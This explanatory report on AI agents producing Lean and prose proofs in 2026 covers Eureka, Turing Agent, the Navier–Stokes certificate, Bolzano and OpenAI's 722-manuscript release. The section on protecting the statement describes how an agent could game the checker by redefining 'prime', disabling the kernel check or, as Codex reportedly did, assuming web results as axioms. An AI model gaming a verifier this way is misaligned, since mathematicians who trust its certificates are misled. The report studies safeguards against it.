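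The harness still matters. On 100 problems from Putnam contests, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop but better in h1 with the same budget. Moalla and colleagues attribute the difference to more efficient use of tools and stored context. The harness also has to return errors quickly and keep the model working, and successful runs took up to 1,123 rounds of reflection.

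Formal proofs of contest problems have become cheap. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with publicly available weights. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems, for an average of $0.17 each. This average includes failed attempts and is based on DeepSeek's list prices for tokens, although the service ran on research computers.

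Eureka also shows how much repeated attempts can help when the verifier rejects wrong proofs. Across eight benchmarks, the first attempt proved 83% of the entries, and restarts from the saved work raised this to 94%. On 24 problems from recent contests, restarts raised the number proved from 5 to 22. The system stops when Lean accepts a proof, so a restart cannot spoil a finished one. The comparison does not show how much the saved work helped, because the restarts also used more computation.

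Open problems remain much harder. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 targets listed as open. One of the eight was the existence of a state of nine quantum systems, each with ten levels, that has the greatest possible entanglement. The 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* are harder still. GPT-6 Astra solved five of them, in attempts that cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution.

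One of the five solutions settles a question that Erdős dated to 1931. He conjectured that if no two different subsets of n positive integers have the same sum, then the largest of the integers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ are an example of such a set. GPT-6 Astra proved that the largest integer can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. It did so in two runs, which cost $405 and $1,384. Two other attempts at this problem failed, as did all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures. None of the failed attempts produced a false proof for someone to check.

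### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translation that treats ordinary integers as natural numbers can make a hard conjecture trivial or a true one false. A correct proof of the mistranslated statement may then establish nothing about the original conjecture.

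Nexus ran into such a problem with the word "density". The natural density of a set of positive integers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. This limit may not exist, because the share can keep rising and falling. The upper density is the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and the lower density is the lowest. In part of Erdős Problem 741, the sums of two members of a set A have positive density, and the question is whether A can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the agent refuted the natural density version and proved the upper density version, while the lower density version is still open.

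In another case, the agent answered a question about real-valued functions from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. Green then explained that the question was meant to be about complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to that version, and the agent proved that it works.

Wrong statements are more common among solved problems than among all problems, because a faulty statement is often easier to settle, as Aletheia's trivial readings were. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements misstate the intended problem, and that an agent settles 40% of these but only 4% of the correct ones. It then returns 20 proofs for wrong statements and 38 for correct ones. The share of wrong statements rises from 5% of all the statements to 34% of those with accepted proofs.

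The agents can help to find these faults. Mathematicians had proved the Poincaré conjecture two decades earlier, so when h1 refuted a formal version of it, the formal version had to be wrong. It lacked a necessary hypothesis. Eureka refuted a task about program correctness for a similar reason. This method works best when the fault makes the statement false or suspiciously easy. If the wrong statement is as hard to prove as the right one, the proof will not look unusual.

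#### How often translations are faithful

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents translate statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science into Lean, using a test set of 143 statements. The paper's harness, also called Turing Agent, writes a Lean statement, compiles it, and compares its assumptions, quantifiers and conclusion with the original. If it finds a discrepancy, it revises the statement and checks again.

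| Base model | Compiled with Turing Agent | Faithful with Turing Agent | Faithful with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% | 29.4% |

The harness helped substantially, but about 40% of the statements that compiled still differed in meaning from the original, even though the harness checks for faithfulness. GPT-6.1 Sol made the final judgments, so some may be wrong. Stronger base models would probably do better. These statements are more complicated than most OEIS conjectures, which concern integers and simple operations on them, so the error rate does not carry over to OEIS Open.

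Chen and colleagues also used the harness to complete three Lean proofs that OpenAI had left unfinished. The first concerned a method for testing whether an algebraic formula always gives zero. The full result covers number systems in which a prime number equals zero, but Turing Agent verified the counterpart for systems in which no prime equals zero. Chen and colleagues disclose this difference, but a reader who saw only the problem's title and that the proof had passed could easily conclude that Lean had verified the full result.

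#### Thousands of accepted proofs

Left to Solve is a public website where anyone can have an AI agent work on an open problem. Its *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* says that 1,939 of the problems already have a Lean statement and that "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." The site soon drew headlines such as Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

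A blog post, Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), objects that thousands of the accepted proofs still need assessment and that many are already labelled as addressing the wrong question, though it doesn't give a count of those labelled. The headline figure therefore counts proofs that passed a checker. The number of open problems they solve, which most mathematicians would want to know, could be far smaller.

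### Protecting the statement

Some safeguards stop an agent from changing the statement or getting an invalid proof past the checker. Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, compiles the agent's submission and a trusted copy of the statement, each in isolation. It rejects the submission unless it proves exactly the same statement and uses the same definitions. Without the second condition, an agent could redefine "prime" so that a conjecture about primes became trivial. Comparator then checks the whole proof with Lean's core program, or kernel, because an agent can switch off this check when it compiles its own file.

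Comparator also restricts which axioms a proof may use. Both of Adamczewski's benchmarks and Eureka permit only Lean's three standard ones. The first says that two statements are equal if each implies the other, the second concerns sets formed by treating related objects as equal, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. A submission with a leftover `sorry` fails because the `sorry` counts as a further axiom. The rule would also have blocked the proofs in Le Duc and Liberti's experiment where Codex assumed results from the web as axioms.

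Even careful proof checkers can give different results. OEIS Open used SafeVerify, an older program with the same purpose as Comparator, and credited Claude Opus 4.8 with resolving 147 conjectures. When Adamczewski repeated the check with Comparator, five of these failed because of an unusual defect in their formal statements, while two proofs that had exceeded SafeVerify's resource limits passed, bringing the total to 144.

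None of these programs can check whether the trusted copy means what a mathematician intended. Someone has to read it, together with any definitions it depends on. This takes far less time than reading the proof, and it can sensibly be done either before or after the agent attempts the problem. The Nexus team had experts check the statement after each solution to an Erdős problem, so they only had to read the few statements that the agent settled. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed every machine-translated statement before the test, which avoids spending $300 on a mistranslated problem.

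*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates whole papers into Lean and also checks theorem statements before trying to prove them. A separate reviewing agent, which can read the file but not edit it, compares the intended theorem with its Lean version and reports any mismatch. The system does not start on the proofs until the review finds no mismatches. In tests on two papers about Erdős problems, it formalized all seven main theorems, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The reviewer is still a language model, and Turing Agent's results show how often such a review can miss a change in meaning.

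### The Navier–Stokes certificate

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, raises two questions about what a certificate covers. The Millennium Prize problem is, roughly, whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof.

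OpenAI says it proved statements C and D of the four in the official description, any one of which would settle the problem. Both allow an outside force, which is needed here to set the fluid in motion because it starts at rest. A singularity without any force would be a stronger result, since it would also prove statement C, but proving C does not show that a singularity can form without a force.

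The Next Web calls the force the central issue and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt about whether the result meets the formal criteria, which is speculation about the company's motives. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that the problem was solved. His judgment carries more weight on the official wording, but people may still reasonably care more about the case without a force. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same formal theorem.

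The certificate does not necessarily support the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean theorem is correct but found that the Lean proof departs from the written one in at least two places. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function using four additional derivatives of the input, while the Lean version requires five, so the Lean proof establishes a weaker lemma than the paper states.

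This discrepancy looks harmless. The written argument depends on a sum of (1 + |k|)⁻³ over the points k of a two-dimensional grid, and the Lean proof uses a similar sum with exponent −4. Such sums are finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so the paper's version of this step seems sound and the Lean version uses a steeper exponent than necessary. The other discrepancy is larger. The Lean proof estimates the effect of pressure by a different method and reaches a different bound, and neither bound simply follows from the other.

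Bastounis and colleagues explain why such gaps arise, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. An agent that has to produce a Lean proof succeeds as soon as the file compiles, whether or not it has followed the original argument. If the original contains an error, the agent has to find a different argument. Turing Agent tries to prevent this with a final review that compares the two arguments and flags any substitution, though a language model again makes the comparison.

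### Whether a certificate is enough

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The AI-generated proof from November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish it.

One view is that nobody needs to read a formal proof that Lean has accepted. Adamczewski calls such a proof definitive, as opposed to mere evidence. On this view, people still have to read the statement and trust the kernel, the three axioms, and the program that compares the statements. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement takes only a few lines once Lean has a definition of the zeta function. A longer proof does not make a wrong statement harder to spot.

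The length of a proof is a reason to prefer a machine checker. If a reader had an independent chance of missing an error on each line, that chance would have to be below about one in 1.7 billion to give a 99% probability of missing none in 17 million lines. No human referee or language model is nearly that reliable. Every proof depends on the same kernel, so a fault in it could affect many results at once, but a second, independently written kernel can repeat the check, and Turing Agent includes such a check.

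Bastounis and colleagues, by contrast, want mathematicians to review an AI's written proof as strictly as any other, even when a Lean version exists. Mathematicians use a paper's lemmas and methods as well as its main theorem, and an error in a lemma or method can spread to later work while the Lean certificate remains valid.

The two views concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first is more convincing as a reason to believe the theorem, provided that independent experts have read the formal statement and its definitions. A certificate is much weaker support for a written proof by the same system, and it may not explain why the theorem is true. After Lean accepted the disproof of the 1931 conjecture, Bloom worked through the argument and found it more natural when restated in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). Bloom and Adamczewski still describe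 the informal accounts of all five solutions as placeholders until human experts write full papers.

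## Bolzano and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: what human review found afterwards

When Lean verifies the proofs, people have to check only the formal statement of each result. Two larger projects in 2026 produced many proofs in ordinary prose, so specialists had to judge them afterwards. Bolzano, an open-source system from Charles University in Prague, made about 3,800 attempts at open problems. An internal OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 problems.

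### How a Bolzano round works

*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner et al., 2026) describes a loop that runs in rounds. In each round, one or more generators, which the paper calls provers, receive the problem and three shared documents. The first collects insights, conjectures and failed approaches, the second contains detailed candidate proofs, and the third explains the current outcome to the researcher. The provers work in parallel and cannot see one another's answers during the round.

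A single verifier then reads all the answers, points out unjustified steps, combines compatible ideas and decides what to keep. Only the verifier can change the shared documents. Finally, a summarizer writes a short account of the round's progress and remaining questions, which agents in later rounds can read.

Bolzano has no separate reviser. The provers in the next round work from the updated documents, and the verifier also revises some of the work by editing the written proofs. Huang and Yang's prompt forbids their verifier from making such repairs. In Bolzano, the next round can catch a bad edit, but the loop never checks edits from the final round. A wrongly accepted lemma can also spread through the shared notes, as it can in Danus.

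In the reported experiments, the agents could not search the web, run code or use any other tool, because the team wanted to test how well the models reason from text alone. The verifier therefore could not open a cited paper or test a counterexample by computer.

Most of the loops in earlier sections stop when the verifier accepts a proof. Bolzano instead runs for a preset number of rounds and then marks the run as completed, whether or not it has solved the problem. This makes the number of model calls predictable; a run with one prover and four rounds takes 12. But because a completed run may not have solved its problem, the team needed a separate screening step to decide which outputs deserved attention.

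### Four experiments, 3,800 attempts

The team first used Bolzano on eight problems chosen by experts, who checked all eight proofs and sometimes suggested a strategy. In later experiments, the team removed this guidance. Agents with web search read research papers, extracted the open problems, excluded those they found were already solved, and wrote a self-contained version of each remaining problem.

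After the runs, a language model looked for substantive claims in the outputs, compared them with the original questions and searched for gaps. People then assessed the promising results. A language model also audited some outputs further, passing a result only if the source paper actually posed the problem and the proof was substantially correct. Partial progress could also pass.

STOC, in the table below, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

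| Source of the problems | Base model | Rounds | Attempts | Promising outputs | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1,600 | 250 | 90 (estimate) |
| Papers accepted at STOC 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 420 | 41 | 4 (confirmed) |
| Earlier papers from STOC and two similar conferences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 900 | 57 | 40 (estimate) |
| Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 880 | 137 | 80 (estimate) |
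| Total | | | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

The total of 214 combines estimates for three of the collections with four confirmed results from STOC 2026. The estimates rely partly on language models' judgments of whether a proof is correct and answers the original question. Zámečník and colleagues consider these estimates reasonable because they heard back from the source papers' authors about many of the results, but they do not report how many authors replied or how often an author rejected a solution. For STOC 2026, they counted only results that they had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. The paper's abstract does not separate the estimates from the confirmed results and says that Bolzano solved about 200 open problems.

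The stricter standard probably explains much of the low STOC count. In the other three collections, an estimated 210 of the 444 promising outputs (47%) count as solved, and the same rate would give about 19 solutions among STOC's 41. Only four of those were confirmed, but the other 37 were not necessarily wrong, and the paper does not report what happened to them. It is also unclear how many of the 210 estimated solutions would pass the check applied to the four.

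If the estimates are right, Bolzano solved 5.6% of the problems, put nothing forward for human assessment on 87%, and was correct in 44% of the outputs it did put forward. These figures are less reliable than those for Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems, where mathematicians graded nearly every candidate solution. The Bolzano team did not systematically review the outputs that screening left out, and some of them may contain correct solutions. The collections may also overlap, in which case the totals count some problems twice.

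The human review found missing assumptions, proofs of weaker versions of the question, invalid arguments and results that were already known, but the paper doesn't give a count for each type. A verifier that checks only whether a proof is valid could catch the invalid arguments, but it would need to search the literature to recognize a known result. It could also accept a proof of a weaker version if the extracted problem already differed from the original question. The team lacked expertise in some of the fields and changed its screening methods between experiments.

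The experiments cannot show how much the loop contributed, because the team did not run the base models alone on the same problems. Every run used only one prover, so the team did not test parallel exploration either.

### The four confirmed results

One of the STOC results is an algorithm for detecting a planted biclique, a hidden pair of groups in a network, with every node in one group connected to every node in the other. The algorithm reads the data once and uses memory proportional to log n. It works when each group has at least Cn^(2/3) nodes, for a constant C, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

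Another paper compares monotone span programs and monotone rank programs, two ways of computing a function with a matrix. The function takes m pairs of bits and returns 1 if both bits in at least one pair are 1. A span program can compute it with 2m rows, but Bolzano proved that a rank program whose matrix has full column rank needs exactly m2ᵐ rows. For ten pairs, that is 20 rows compared with 10,240.

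The third result is a degree-four polynomial in two variables, with rational coefficients and a bowl-shaped graph, that is zero or negative at only one point. That point is irrational, so the inequality has a solution that cannot be written exactly as a pair of fractions. The last result concerns quantum states that combine "all zeros" and "all ones" with unequal weights. Bolzano proved that any circuit that joins two such states, or splits one into two, needs a depth that grows at least in proportion to log n. The source paper had left one case open.

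The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these results in private correspondence in June and July 2026. For the polynomial and the quantum states, they reviewed only the main idea. Their review is good evidence that the approach works, but an error in a later step could still invalidate either proof.

### What OpenAI released

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a public repository, all produced by the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Constantin (*OpenAI maths release*, 2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of results and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

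*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, groups manuscripts on related results into families. One family concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain systems of constraints. According to the catalogue, one manuscript in this family proves the conjecture, while others directly prove hardness results for specific problems. The direct proofs rely on established theorems, so an error in the proof of the conjecture would not affect them. In other families, one manuscript depends on another, so a single error can invalidate both.

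OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That amounts to about 234 problems solved in full, or 6% of those attempted. The similarity to Bolzano's 5.6% means little, because OpenAI's problems included some of the best known in mathematics. The paper also contrasts OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

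#### How much OpenAI had checked

Lean was the main check that OpenAI made public. By October 8, OpenAI had formalized 300 headline results from the 719 manuscripts that remained after three withdrawals, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge. Liu describes about half of the original manuscripts as unverified at release. On October 10, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean certificate for a headline result also does not verify the rest of the manuscript.

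According to the repository, the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some unformalized results "could have issues". OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes no review of the manuscripts by mathematicians before their release, though the company had consulted an advisory group about how to publish the results. Constantin also reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the manuscripts.

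OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The two results that did not follow the standard procedure were a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of spaces and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person had edited for readability. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

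None of this establishes whether the agent ran a generate, verify and correct loop. Three hours of computation is ample time for checking and revision, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether a separate verifier read the proofs or what grounds it would have had for rejecting one. The prompts and reasoning summaries could help answer this, but OpenAI published them for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object to the label "reasoning traces" in the repository, because the summaries are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. The release is therefore evidence of what a strong agent can produce, but it provides little evidence of how much verification and revision contributed.

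### The corrections so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch, a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and replaced an outdated citation. Some changes fixed errors, while others only made a manuscript clearer. OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, so readers can see what it changed.

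On October 10, Leech and colleagues still counted three withdrawals and 14 repaired manuscripts, and described such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. In notes from November, Liu repeats these numbers as the count for the first few days.

The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but this is only a lower bound on the share that need correcting. Reviewers can find errors only in manuscripts they read closely, and even then they may miss some. Suppose 10% of the manuscripts, or about 72, contained a fatal error. If specialists had closely read 5% of the manuscripts in the first few days and caught 80% of the fatal errors in them, they would have found about three. The small number of early withdrawals is therefore compatible with a high error rate.

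OSVerify found repairable mistakes in all 11 preprints it examined, which supports this caution, though the 11 all made major claims and were not a random sample. The mistakes suggest that repairable errors are common in the release, but they do not show how many of its theorems are false.

A random sample would give a much better estimate of the share of manuscripts that are invalid. If specialists closely read 50 randomly chosen manuscripts without Lean proofs and found 10 of them invalid, the share among all such manuscripts would probably be between 10% and 34%. Waiting for readers to report errors cannot give this estimate, because they will probably concentrate on the most famous results.

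### What the two projects disclosed

Both projects published how many problems they attempted. They differ more in what they revealed about failures and in when the review took place.

| | Bolzano | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,800 | About 4,000 |
| Put forward | 485 outputs, for human assessment | 722 manuscripts in 372 families, for the public |
| Claimed full solutions | About 214, mostly estimated | About 234 |
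| Strongest confirmation | Authors of the source papers, for 4 results (2 by main idea only) | Lean, for 300 headline results |
| Information about failures | Counts by collection and a list of failure types | Number of problems attempted; explanations of withdrawn manuscripts |
| Timing of human review | Partly before publication | Mainly after publication |

Bolzano's paper describes the harness, the rounds and the screening, so it explains the process better than OpenAI's repository does. The repository is more useful for examining individual results, because anyone can read the manuscripts, run the Lean files and follow the corrections. Neither project reported how many wrong proofs its agent had accepted as correct. For Bolzano, the difference between 485 promising outputs and 214 solutions gives a rough idea of that number, though the 271 others also include known results, partial answers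 and 37 outputs from STOC papers that may be correct.

Bolzano's team sent its candidate solutions to the people who had posed the questions, and these people were well placed to judge whether a result answered them. OpenAI instead published its manuscripts all at once and left mathematicians to decide which to read.

### Who does the checking

In First Proof's October round, thirty reviewers spent two days on at most 50 solutions, or at least 1.2 reviewer-days per solution. At that rate, reviewing the 419 remaining OpenAI manuscripts without Lean proofs would take roughly 500 reviewer-days. The true figure is probably much higher, because First Proof chooses problems with short proofs and recruits suitable specialists in advance. The profession as a whole could manage even several thousand reviewer-days, but only a few people may be able to judge a given manuscript, and they have their own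 research to do.

More than three dozen mathematicians described the release to The Verge, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Signal Desk adds that the work of checking falls on people outside OpenAI. The company gets publicity on release day, while a specialist who spends a week confirming a proof may get little credit.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is the independent panel that OpenAI consulted. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the release, restated the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A model can now produce arguments that its user cannot understand or verify. OpenAI listed itself as the author of the manuscripts and named no human authors, so no individual has publicly taken on these duties.

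AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models or, if they continued, to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI continued, and published only an average for the computation and the prompts for ten results. It adopted a public procedure for revisions and citations, and says it drew on the group's advice.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which formed in September to protect mathematics as a human activity, rejected the release altogether. In its statement, AHM (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for this work and that OpenAI ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice. It calls publishing more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao shared the statement, according to 金融界.

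OpenAI says it wants the results to enable further progress in mathematics, and argues that it must keep testing its internal models to build better tools for scientists. It says it is working to release the model, and it will fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major results produced by AI. A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes review, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair, as part of an iterative process.

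OpenAI had a stronger case for publishing its results than for publishing all 722 manuscripts on one day, more than half of them without a Lean proof. Once a company has a proof, keeping it secret could leave mathematicians working for years on a question the company has already answered. AGMAI, which had received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, recommends that companies responsibly release any significant results they produce. But OpenAI could have released the formalized results first and paid specialists to check the others in stages, while announcing which problems it believed it had solved.

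Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects to calling results "solved" when the community has not had a chance to verify them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman accepts claims verified in Lean but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority, because mathematicians who trust the certificate have not convinced themselves that the argument works. The objection applies more strongly to the unformalized manuscripts, which had neither a certificate nor an independent human check on the day of their release.
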